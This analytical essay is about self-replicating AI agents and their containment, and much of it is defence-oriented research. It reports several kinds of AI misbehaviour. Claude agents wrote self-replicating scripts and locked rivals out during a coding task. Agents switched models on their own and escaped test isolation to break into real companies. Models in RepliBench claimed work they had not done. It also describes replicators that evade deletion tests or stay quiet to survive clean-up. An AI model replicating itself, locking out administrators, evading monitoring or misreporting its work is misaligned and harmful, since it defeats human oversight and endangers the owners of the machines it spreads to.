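### An outbreak in many countries

A government that wants help from abroad will first have to show what is happening and who is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which players acted as the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution, or identifying the attacker, emerged as the key need for an international response. This is plausible because an attack of unknown origin looks much like an attack by a hostile state.

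The July incident was a favourable case for attribution. OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Both companies were willing to talk, and they established where the attack came from within a day of OpenAI's July 19 alert. If the attacker had been an open-weight model on stolen servers, no developer would have had matching records.

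The United States and China could exchange this kind of information through a channel for AI incidents, which the US government announced after a summit in September 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could be especially useful in an outbreak on household devices. Many cheap TV boxes come from Chinese factories, and the models that replicated at Palisade came from a Chinese company. American officials could use the channel to ask for a software update from a manufacturer they have no power over. They could also explain a sudden disconnection before China mistook it for an attack. But neither government could use the channel to order a clean-up in a third country.

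Suppose a replicator doubles every three days, and a quarter of the devices it can infect are in countries that do nothing. Defenders in all other countries remove half of the copies there each day. If every country did this, a million copies would fall to one in about a month. But with some countries doing nothing, the total would double about every nine days, because copies in those countries would keep reinfecting the rest. Even if the other countries removed every copy the moment it appeared, the total would still double every 12 days.

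The outbreak would start to shrink if the inactive countries removed about 7.5% of their copies a day while the rest of the world kept removing half of theirs. A government with a good clean-up at home may therefore gain more by helping the slowest countries, for instance with filters for their internet providers, than by speeding up its own response.

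## What must be understood about replicating AI, and why before stronger models arrive?

Defenders would need to know how fast copies multiply on real networks, whether the copies keep following their original instructions, and what they do to each other and to people who delete them. Nobody has measured any of this in a population of AI replicators. It makes sense to study these questions soon because the first replicators will probably be slow and clumsy, which gives researchers time to watch them. This reasoning holds as long as early replicators resemble later ones, and it doesn't justify relaxing prevention.

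### The argument in four premises

1. Replicators are likely to appear outside laboratories.
2. Attempts to eradicate them may fail.
3. Early replicators will be slow and make many mistakes.
4. Knowledge gained from them can guide decisions that later replicators would leave no time for.

The forecast that replicators will appear has the best support. Palisade Research and the university team whose worm Clark describes have built working prototypes from models anyone can download, so an outbreak requires only someone willing to start it. The evidence that eradication may fail is weaker, because it comes from conventional malware like Conficker and from calculations.

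The prediction that early replicators will be slow fits some kinds better than others. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days on household devices. But Palisade's agents needed less than an hour per copy on prepared GPU servers, so an outbreak among exposed servers could be fast from the start. The number of such servers would then limit its spread, and researchers would have little time to watch it grow.

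A population of 100 copies would grow to a million in 40 days if it doubled every three days, but in only about 13 hours if it doubled every hour. In 40 days, researchers could capture some copies, see how they respond to deletion and tell internet providers what they found, but with only 13 hours, the providers would have to rely on what they already knew.

Whether lessons from weak replicators apply to strong ones is also an empirical question, but nobody can fully answer it until strong ones exist. Experiments can't settle how much money should go to this research instead of, say, replacing insecure TV boxes, because that is a judgement about priorities.

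### Five unknowns that would change the response

| Unknown | One possible answer and what follows | Another possible answer and what follows |
|---|---|---|
| Growth on real networks | Copies double every ten days: removing 7% a day holds them steady | Copies double every day: defenders must remove half each day, so disconnecting networks may be more realistic |
| Whether copies keep their goals | They do: one captured copy reveals what the population is for | They don't: defenders must keep capturing new copies, and limits set by the makers may stop working |
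| Stealth or aggression | Quiet copies do best: the search has to continue after the damage stops | Aggressive copies do best: hospitals and other critical systems need protection first |
| How copies treat each other | They cooperate: cutting the links between them weakens all of them | They fight: the disruption helps defenders find them |
| Use of spare computing power | They leave it idle: a slow clean-up does little harm | They use it for fraud or attacks: fast disconnection is worth the cost to owners |

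The removal rates come from the formula 1 − 2^(−1/T), where T is the doubling time in days. The other four unknowns depend largely on whether the population changes as it spreads, and in which direction.

### What evolution requires

A population evolves by natural selection if its members differ (variation), offspring share their parents' differences (inheritance), and those differences affect how many surviving offspring each member leaves (selection). A replicator that copies its weights file exactly lacks variation, so selection can't improve the model itself. The Dispute Index also treats self-improvement and copying as separate issues.

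The rest of an agent can vary. An agent that copies its prompt as a file reproduces every character, but one that writes a new prompt for its successor may drop or reword a line. Suppose a line has a 1% chance of disappearing in each generation. After 50 generations, about 40% of lineages will have lost it (1 − 0.99^50), even if it has no effect on copying. If the line told the agent to stop after three copies, lineages without it would also produce more offspring and soon make up most of the population. The notes that helped later copies in Anthropic's tests are inherited in the same way.

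Selection takes many generations. Suppose one copy in 10,000 has notes that let it leave 20% more successors. This version would catch up with the original in number after about 50 generations, since 1.2^50 is roughly 9,100. That would take more than six months at four days per generation, or about two days at one hour per generation. The longest chain in the Toronto experiment had seven generations, enough for the better version to grow only from one copy in 10,000 to fewer than four. The experiments so far were too short to show whether AI replicators evolve.

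### A model that writes its own offspring

*Self-Replicating Language Models*, by Arend Hintze of Dalarna University in Sweden, tests whether language models can meet all three conditions. It starts from an old puzzle. If a machine builds its offspring from a complete description of itself, the description would seem to need a description of the description, and so on forever. The mathematician John von Neumann solved this by using one description twice. The machine follows it as instructions to build the offspring, then copies it into the offspring without interpreting it. Cells do much the same with DNA, which they read to make proteins and copy when they divide.

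In Hintze's version, the description is a piece of text called a genome:

1. A program called "the box" runs the genome, which writes the code for a new model and for training it.
2. The box runs that code, which trains the new model to reproduce the genome.
3. The box prompts the trained model, which writes out a genome of its own.
4. The box runs that genome, and the cycle starts again.

The model writes one byte (roughly one character) at a time and chooses each byte partly at random, so it sometimes makes mistakes, which are the mutations. The box has no network access, and offspring can't read their parents' files, so they can't take a shortcut by copying the weights.

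Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome, which was 1,791 bytes long and built a model with about 1.2 million parameters. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring had exact copies of the genome. If errors occur independently at each byte, that is about one error in every 5,400 bytes, and a 10,000-byte genome would be copied perfectly only 16% of the time. Copying longer genomes reliably therefore requires much more accurate models.

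All 17 imperfect offspring failed to reproduce, because almost any change to computer code breaks it. To find out whether harmless mutations pass to later generations, Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer ignores. One offspring had a misspelled word in a comment and could still reproduce. All 20 of its offspring had the same misspelling, as did all 20 offspring of one of them.

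Other models could also write a working genome. Five of nine flagship models did, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14–32 billion parameters (Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B). None of the 18 models run in compressed form on local hardware succeeded, though the largest had 30 billion parameters. Such a replicator can be tiny, even though writing one takes a capable model.

### What selection did to the replicators

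To observe selection, Hintze designed a bad replicator with a model of about 27,000 parameters. It had 24 offspring, but only 5.5% were exact copies. That is an average of 1.3, barely enough for it to replace itself. A population of 100 nearly died out in the first few generations, when only 7 to 12 members could reproduce. Then two mutations spread through the whole population, one that made the model slightly larger and one that made it learn faster. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies.

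An earlier run selected parents by how few resources they used to replicate, without checking whether their offspring could reproduce. One mutant had damaged its own settings so badly that it hardly trained its model, so it used very few resources. It took 99 of the 100 parent slots in generation 17, and the population was extinct in generation 18.

Hintze then followed three single family lines for much longer, each carrying something extra in its genome:

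| Extra content | Did selection act on it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A short story | No | The story lost its title and shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes, while the cost of a copy fell more than 20,000-fold |
| 100 facts | No | After 300 steps, 26 of the lines had changed and the model answered 84 questions correctly, down from 100 |
| A controller for a simple game | Yes | It played perfectly after 107 steps, or 1.25 hours on one GPU |

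These results bear on whether copies would keep their goals. Like the story, an instruction that doesn't help an agent spread will slowly be lost to errors if each copy has to write it out again. An AI worm that copies a text file avoids most of these errors, so we can't use the laboratory rate of decay to predict its behaviour. The tendency to decay still matters, because a criminal who writes "attack only this company" into a worm may assume that the line will last.

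The family line with the story also lost its attention layer, the part of a language model that relates different pieces of a text to each other. It could copy its genome without that layer. Selection for copying that used fewer resources made this replicator simpler, although people often assume that evolution will make AI replicators more capable.

In the game experiment, selection didn't penalize the use of computing power, so an early mutation that doubled the computing needed for each copy survived. A replicator on hijacked TV boxes doesn't pay for its electricity, so it might also waste a great deal of computing power, unless heavy use makes owners or internet providers notice it.

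Hintze warns that someone could select a tiny replicator to exploit a security weakness instead of playing a game. This may be difficult. The game had 80 trials, so a slightly better controller got a slightly better score, but many break-ins either work or fail, which gives selection no partial success to build on. The tiny models also needed the box to run and train them, and most victims' machines have nothing similar.

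### When the weights themselves mutate

Training every offspring from scratch takes a lot of computation. In another set of experiments, the model passed on its weights directly, and the program that copied them made small random changes. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. Their game scores rose from 50% to only 57–60% on average. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out as damaging changes accumulated.

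Twelve populations survived at that rate because they stopped mutating. In each one, a random change had turned part of the mutation instruction into a comment, so the program copied the weights perfectly from then on. Copies with this change took over because none of their offspring were defective. When Hintze tried to prevent this by not letting exact copies reproduce, all 80 further populations died out.

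If large models behaved this way, early study would become more valuable, because a population that copies its weights exactly would keep the same abilities and weaknesses. Defenders could use a flaw that researchers found in one copy against all of them.

### Teaching a real model's offspring

The last experiment used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, an ordinary pre-trained model with 600 million parameters. The model was too small to compose a genome itself, so Hintze fine-tuned it to write one out. When run, the genome had this parent model generate a large amount of text, then trained a blank model of the same size to imitate the parent on that text.

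The largest version of this training used about 2 billion tokens and took two days on an H200 data-centre GPU, or three on a high-end gaming card. The child could copy the genome well, but it kept only about a third of its parent's advantage over random guessing on standard tests. A fitted curve suggests this share would level off at about 41% with more training, although a straight line fits the data equally well. At least one child's genome could train a grandchild, but Hintze didn't measure the grandchild's knowledge, and expects each generation to lose more.

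Copying the same model's weights file over a gigabit connection would take about ten seconds, so an agent would not need to train copies of itself from scratch. Producing 100 better-trained child models on one gaming graphics card would take about four and a half years, which rules out this kind of evolution for now.

A more plausible route is to copy the weights exactly, then fine-tune the copy on a collection of text that it inherits and adds to. Hintze calls this "Lamarckian", after the theory that parents pass on traits they acquire in life, but his paper doesn't test it. This route deserves a careful experiment sooner than the other routes because it would combine easy copying with real change in the model, and fine-tuning can cost very little.

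### Parasites, and programs that played dead

Researchers have watched digital replicators evolve for more than 30 years. In 1990 the American ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a virtual computer in which short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. He started with one program of 80 instructions and allowed random errors in the code. Soon programs of only 45 instructions appeared, which had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' code instead. These parasites spread quickly because they were short, but they couldn't reproduce without hosts. Some hosts then evolved resistance, and others evolved ways to take processor time from the parasites.

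Some copies of an AI worm could become parasites on the others. In the Toronto design, copies on weak machines rely on a model running elsewhere. A variant that never installed a model, even on machines that could run one, would spread faster and leave the computing to other copies. If such variants became common, every copy would have to wait longer for each answer, and the whole population would slow down. The slowdown would help defenders, but they could miss its cause if they didn't know to look for it.

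A result from another system, Avida, should worry anyone who plans to remove copies by testing for them. Its co-creator Charles Ofria wanted to stop programs from evolving to replicate faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted the ones that had sped up. Replication rates in the main population eventually rose anyway. The test environment's inputs were always the same, and the programs had evolved to respond to them by not replicating. They did this without understanding the test, because Ofria's deletions had selected the programs that passed it. He then made the inputs less predictable.

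Clean-up can change a population even without new mutations. Suppose 1% of an AI worm's copies have notes that keep them quiet, so defenders remove only 5% of the quiet copies each day, but 50% of the others. Leaving aside new copies, the population falls by more than 99% in ten days, and quiet copies now make up 86% of what is left. If they double every three days, removing 5% a day is far too little to keep the population from growing again. Defenders who look only at the falling total would think they had nearly won.

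When few machines are left to infect, a copy can gain by removing a rival, as Mirai did when it shut down other malware on the devices it infected. So selection may favour stealth where defenders are the main threat, and aggression where copies mostly compete with each other. Researchers could test this in a closed network by varying how hard administrators look for copies and how many machines are free.

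### Claude agents fighting over a machine

In August 2026 Anthropic published experiments on groups of Claude agents. 新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, describes one experiment in which three agents running the same model worked on a single service. Each had to rewrite it in a different programming language, and only the agent whose version ended up running would complete its task. Anthropic hadn't told the agents about each other.

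When their work kept disappearing, the agents concluded that somebody was sabotaging them. They wrote scripts to shut down their rivals' programs. They then made the scripts replicate so that they would be harder to remove, and some agents used administrator rights to lock the others out. According to Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026), the fighting began within four hours of the agents noticing each other.

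The replicating scripts were small programs, and no agent copied its model. But the agents made them without being told to make anything that replicates, to protect their work during an ordinary programming job. This is better evidence of how replication might begin by accident than a test that orders an agent to survive.

Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. Some fights ended in a lockout, others with the rivals giving up, in a truce, or without a clear result. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, according to 新智元. The agents removed their malicious scripts, wrote apologies in the project's files and asked a human to step in.

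Copies of a replicator might fight less, because they would usually have the same instructions and could know about each other. The Toronto worm's copies, for example, shared stolen passwords. But a TV box with 4 gigabytes of memory has no room for two models, so even copies with the same goal could get in each other's way. A fight would use up computing power and leave obvious traces, but an agent that can lock out a rival can lock out an administrator in the same way. Defenders shouldn't rely on agents to stop fighting, since someone launching a worm could train an open-weight model to continue.

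Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) argues that harmless quirks in individual agents may add up to unwanted results in a group. This is a reason to study populations of replicators, because tests on one copy can't show what happens when thousands compete.

### Agents that change their own model

An agent can also change by switching to another model. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reported in September that the security lab Irregular had seen agents do this without being told to. Irregular called it "agentic self-modification". For a replicator, switching models would be a much bigger change than rewording a prompt, because a model that is more capable or less likely to refuse could then act on the same notes and instructions.

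Switching would also bring back the variation that exact copying removes. If an agent passes its new model on to its successors, different lineages will run on different models, and selection can act between them. In Palisade's tests against the first target, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy in 7% of runs and Qwen3.6-27B in 27%, counting refusals as failures. The comparison is rough because the two models had different harnesses, but a lineage that switched to the second would probably spread faster, partly because that model refuses less often. The population as a whole could then refuse to replicate less often, even if nobody changed any model's weights.

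Defenders would then have to keep checking which models a population was using, because a trick that worked on one model might fail after a switch. It isn't known how often agents would switch models during an outbreak. A closed network with several models available for download would be a good place to measure this.

### Would the lessons carry over?

Sceptics can fairly object that laboratory populations are poor guides to real ones. Tierra's programs were 80 instructions long, and Hintze's models were confined to an environment that ran and trained them. Anthropic's network had open devices and a separate server for the model in charge. Growth rates from any of these experiments are likely to be wrong for the internet. Knowledge about particular models also goes out of date quickly, because the next version may not make the mistakes that hold back today's agents.

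General mechanisms should carry over better than numbers. Tierra's parasites, Avida's test-dodgers and Hintze's sterile mutant arose in very different systems, but in each one selection favored whatever left more copies under the rules, including traits the designer hadn't intended. The same is likely to happen with AI worms if the differences between them are inherited.

Researchers can also check how well their findings transfer. They could study a replicator on eight devices, record their predictions for 100 devices with administrators deleting copies, and then run the larger test. If the predictions failed, nobody should trust them for an outbreak in millions of homes. But defenders would have some reason to use them if they held, though going from 100 devices to the open internet would still be a large step.

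### Understanding doesn't remove any copies

Conficker illustrates this objection. Analysts understood it well enough to predict every web address that infected computers would contact, yet nearly a million machines were still infected six years later. Money for studying replicators could instead pay for security updates, and no further experiment is needed to show that default passwords help worms spread.

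But that understanding did let defenders cut off Conficker's operators, which they couldn't have done by cleaning machines one at a time. Research is most useful where the answer would change a decision. A government that can remove 15% of copies a day would shrink a population that doubles every five days, where the threshold is 13%, but not one that doubles every three days, where the threshold is 21%. With a good measurement of the doubling time, the government would know whether to continue the clean-up or start disconnecting networks.

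### "They are coming anyway"

Even if somebody is bound to release a replicator, prevention can still affect when that happens, how many machines it can reach and how capable its model is. The argument for early study therefore doesn't justify weak prevention, but the belief that replicators are inevitable can become an excuse for it. A company that holds this belief may see little point in delaying a risky model or securing its servers.

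The argument for early study depends on prevention. Researchers have time to learn only while replicators are slow, and replicators stay slow partly because exposed GPU servers are scarce and small models make mistakes. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects the gap in small models' abilities to close by the end of 2026. A developer that publishes a small model capable of running the whole cycle, arguing that replicators are coming anyway, leaves less time to study the weaker ones.

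## Who tests for replication, and is the research itself safe?

Government institutes, research groups and AI companies test parts of replication. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI now has a rule that would hold back a model simply because it can replicate. Both relaxed their rules between 2024 and 2026, while models were getting much better at replicating. Researchers can study replicators safely if they isolate them well, but in 2026 agents in security tests broke into real companies because the isolation failed.

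### How replication left the release rules

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) listed replication as one of two abilities that could trigger stronger safeguards. It based the policy loosely on the safety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model would need level 3 safeguards if it succeeded at half of a set of replication tasks with nobody trying to stop it, or if it could do so with a better harness or a little more training. Those safeguards included securing the weights well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them. Anthropic promised to pause training if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time.

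In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the trigger with a checkpoint. If a model reached it, the company would test the model further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but the model wouldn't automatically need them. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had set the original trigger provisionally while it learned more about the danger, and had since decided that replication at that level didn't call for level 3 safeguards.

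Air and colleagues report that Anthropic dropped replication from these thresholds in its February 2026 rewrite. The version in force since July has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and one for automated research. The changelog gives no specific reason for leaving replication out.

OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. It had previously treated replication as part of "Model Autonomy", one of the risks it tracked most closely. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) splits up that category and makes autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) a "research category". OpenAI tests models in its tracked categories before each major release, publishes the results and won't deploy a model above a threshold without safeguards. For research categories, it promises only to develop better tests and threat models,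 and to share summaries where feasible.

A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI made the change because its account of how replication would cause severe harm wasn't mature enough, and it left open the possibility of tracking replication again. Its definition of ARA covers only severe harm that doesn't involve abilities it tracks elsewhere, such as hacking. To reach the "high" threshold for hacking, a model must automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations. A worm that used known flaws to spread through neglected machines might fit neither category.

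Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, included autonomy among its risk areas, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024). Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* has misalignment levels for stealth and situational awareness, meaning how well a model understands its own circumstances. These abilities would help a model escape its developer's notice, but a worm released by a criminal could spread without much of either.

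METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. Only Magic, which builds coding models, listed ARA by name among the threats it covers. Some of the others used broader terms, such as "loss of control" or "advanced autonomy". California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks, but it lets the developers define those thresholds.

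### Was dropping the threshold a mistake?

Anthropic's reasoning makes sense for a model whose weights stay on the company's servers. The 2023 test assumed that nobody would intervene, so a model could pass it and still be easy to stop. Anthropic already uses level 3 protections because of the risk from chemical and biological weapons, so restoring the old trigger would add few safeguards.

METR, then called ARC Evals, advised Anthropic on the 2023 tests. It has given reasons to be wary of a single threshold. METR (2024) aimed for a continuous measure of dangerous abilities in its guidance on testing autonomy, so that developers could forecast progress and see how much safety margin was left. Its researchers also disagreed about whether agents that could barely survive would ever become dangerous, so a threshold set at that level might hold back models that would never be more than a nuisance.

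A small model could spread across badly secured machines without crossing any of the thresholds that remain. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B replicated onto a third of its easy targets, and it is nowhere near replacing a company's researchers. These results count against another argument that supporters of the change could make, that any model able to survive against real defenders would first cross the thresholds for hacking or automated research.

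Critics also argue that a company should not wait to fully understand a threat before defending against it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, argued that defending only against moves you can describe in detail is "doomed", particularly for autonomous replication. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another commentary on the change, welcomed the research categories but warned that models might undermine safeguards unnoticed.

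A broader complaint is that companies loosen their rules too easily. In a later commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that a developer must sometimes relax a rule when it has good evidence. But he wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because they will be tempted to find excuses when rushing to release a model.

The main drawback of these changes is probably lost information. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month that it rewrote its policy. Three months later, Palisade published its finding that the model had produced working copies in 81% of runs. If replication had still been a formal threshold, Anthropic would have had to measure it before the release. A replication score is worth publishing even if it doesn't lead a company to delay the model.

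### What companies and institutes still test

Anthropic's regular risk reports still cover replication, but in a narrower form. The August 2026 report, according to Mowshowitz's commentary, lists "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" among eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. Self-exfiltration means a model copies its own weights out of the company. Anthropic argued that its current models are bad at acting covertly and that it would probably catch and contain an attempt. It rated the overall risk from misaligned models as low.

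Mowshowitz agreed with that rating for now but doubted that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from getting out. His best evidence is that Anthropic's monitoring missed real break-ins by Claude, which Anthropic found only after a disclosure by OpenAI led it to search for them. He also found it odd that the report's core threats exclude hacking. This omission matters for replication because a criminal could use Claude to launch a worm that runs on an open-weight model, without Claude's weights leaving Anthropic.

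OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, partly to comply with Californian and European rules. The highest of its three tiers for loss of control includes a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". This is close to what a replicator would need to survive a clean-up. But a model in that tier would also outperform leading experts on most complex projects, which a worm on TV boxes wouldn't need to do. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

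The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published the most detailed government work on replication. Its *RepliBench* tests the parts of replication separately, and the best model scored above 50% on the hardest versions of only 9 of the 20 task groups. No model could pass a simulated identity check, which required a fake ID and a matching selfie, though UK AISI expected better image generators to change that soon.

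These tests were designed to provide reassurance. A model that can't do every part probably can't replicate by itself, but success at every part doesn't prove that it can. The tests therefore provide less reassurance as models pass more of them. UK AISI lists complete tests in realistic security environments as a direction for future research.

A failed test may also be misleading. UK AISI found models that claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, refused after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skipped steps that seemed unethical. A model that can solve 70% of the tasks but avoids a third of those would score 47%, just below Anthropic's 2023 threshold.

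### What would make a test useful for containment?

A test that tells defenders what to do would need more than any experiment so far has included.

| What to include | Why it matters for containment | Closest test so far |
|---|---|---|
| The whole cycle | A model may do each part but fail to combine them | Palisade's chain across four countries, with target addresses supplied |
| Active defenders | The population shrinks if they remove copies fast enough | The Shanghai cluster test, where an automated process removed copies but no people looked for them |
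| Realistic devices | Passwords, updates and memory limit where copies can run | Anthropic's TV boxes, which ran a model that didn't spread |
| Several generations | Errors or useful notes may build up | The Toronto worm, which reached seven generations with copying tools written by people |
| Behaviour without an order to replicate | Ordinary use might start an outbreak | Claude agents that wrote replicating scripts while competing over a service |

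The most useful result would be the average number of successors that each copy leaves before defenders remove it. Researchers could run the same worm against a network with no defences, then add monitoring software, and then a security team. They could then tell companies how quickly defenders would have to find a copy to bring the average below one. The average would also be the kind of continuous measure that METR wanted.

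Such a test would have to be fairly large. Suppose researchers follow 20 copies and count 14 successors. The average is 0.7 per copy, but because of chance the true figure could plausibly be from 0.4 to 1.2, so the outbreak might be shrinking or growing. With 200 copies and 140 successors, the range narrows to about 0.6–0.8.

Capability and propensity need separate tests because the two tests require opposite conditions. To measure capability, researchers should use the best available harness and a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI does this for its tracked categories, and if it plans to publish the weights, its framework calls for the tests to include further training of the model. OpenAI also treats the result as a lower bound, since people may later find better ways to use the model. To measure propensity, researchers need the model as customers will use it, doing ordinary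 work that gives it some reason to copy itself but no instruction to do so.

A model may behave differently if it detects signs that it is being tested, so even a good propensity test can give the wrong result. Developers can partly check for this by searching records of real use for attempts at replication. They can't do this for an open-weight model running on someone else's computer.

### Should researchers publish their replicators?

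The researchers who ran the two largest public experiments made opposite choices about publication. Guan and colleagues, whose worm spread through a laboratory network for a week, kept its code, settings and experimental data private. They also removed details from their paper, including some of the worm's tools and how it organises its reasoning. Before publishing, they took advice from university officials and informed several Canadian government bodies. Air and colleagues at Palisade published their prompts, set-up scripts and records of their runs.

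Each choice looks reasonable given what an attacker would gain. Palisade mostly used simple or publicly available harnesses and attacked easy flaws it had planted itself. A criminal who downloaded the files would still have to find real machines to attack. Publication lets other researchers check the results and repeat the test on new models.

The Toronto team's harness would be much more useful to a criminal. The researchers think it makes up for much of what a small model doesn't know about hacking, so releasing it would give away the hardest part of the work. Other people could then build on it, as they did with Mirai after someone published its source code.

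Withholding the code also has drawbacks. Without the data, outsiders can't resolve the inconsistency in the team's figures for how much of the network the worm controlled. Security companies can't test their products against the worm either. A skilled team could probably build something similar from the published description, so secrecy delays misuse but doesn't prevent it.

The balance could also shift for Palisade, because anyone can put a newer model into a published set-up. In Palisade's own tests of small Qwen models, a new version succeeded where the previous one had always failed. Files that are fairly harmless today may become more dangerous even if nobody changes them, so Palisade should reconsider this choice each time it updates the experiment.

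### Vetted access

One compromise is to publish the results but share the replicator only with vetted people. Guan and colleagues plan to release their test network and document how they contained the worm, so that others can build safe laboratories. They are also working with the University of Toronto on a process that would let qualified researchers request the code under a usage agreement.

The danger of a leak grows with the number of groups that hold a copy of the worm. If each of 50 groups had a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%. It would be safer to keep the worm at one or two sites and let security companies send their defences there for testing. An institute such as UK AISI could host it and publish the results. Outside researchers would have less freedom to examine the worm, but most defenders mainly need to know whether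 their product stops it.

### Keeping a replicator inside the laboratory

A replicator escaping a test is worse than an ordinary agent escaping, because stopping the test wouldn't stop the copies outside. Nobody has reported such an escape, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's failures in 2026 show how one could start. In both cases, the people running the tests believed the agents were isolated.

The Toronto team took several precautions against this kind of mistake. It enforced the isolation from outside the virtual machines and made the worm pass a check at launch. The worm also had built-in limits and did not conceal itself, which would have made it easier to find and stop if the isolation had failed.

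Palisade ran its four-country chain on rented machines that reached each other over the public internet. Fixed target addresses made a stray attack less likely, but one wrong address could have sent an agent with hacking tools to a stranger's computer. The experiment showed that the chain worked on ordinary rented machines, but researchers could get most of that evidence from a closed network with artificial delays between the machines.

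Guan and colleagues call for shared standards for this kind of research. Researchers who build AI worms have no common equivalent of the safety levels that biologists use for germs. A sensible minimum would be to test before every run whether the network can reach the internet, keep real passwords off the network, and have someone on duty who can cut the power.

### Would the tests give enough warning?

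Testing a small open-weight model after its release gives no warning, because attackers can download it as soon as researchers can. Its developer could test it before release and delay publication. Otherwise, the warning has to come from testing closed models, which are usually stronger and reach a given level of skill first.

Palisade's results suggest how long that warning might be. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, produced working copies in 16% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. By early May 2026, Palisade had measured 33% for the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B. The harnesses differed, so the comparison is rough, but open-weight models took at most about six months to catch up with that closed model. This makes the companies' decision to stop treating replication as a threshold more harmful, because the best early evidence about future open-weight worms comes from their models.

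Outside researchers also can't test models that a company doesn't release. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's August report covers a model that is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and that the company plans to use only internally. Developers could give defenders a longer warning by publishing replication scores for such models, without including details that help attackers.

To estimate when a model that fits on a cheap device will catch up with the largest models, researchers would need to run the same test on several sizes of model in each new generation and track how quickly the smallest ones improve. Results from the largest models alone don't show this. Six months' warning might be enough for cloud companies to tighten their customer checks and for businesses to fix exposed servers. Replacing millions of TV boxes would take far longer, so their makers and sellers would have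 to start before any test gave a clear warning.
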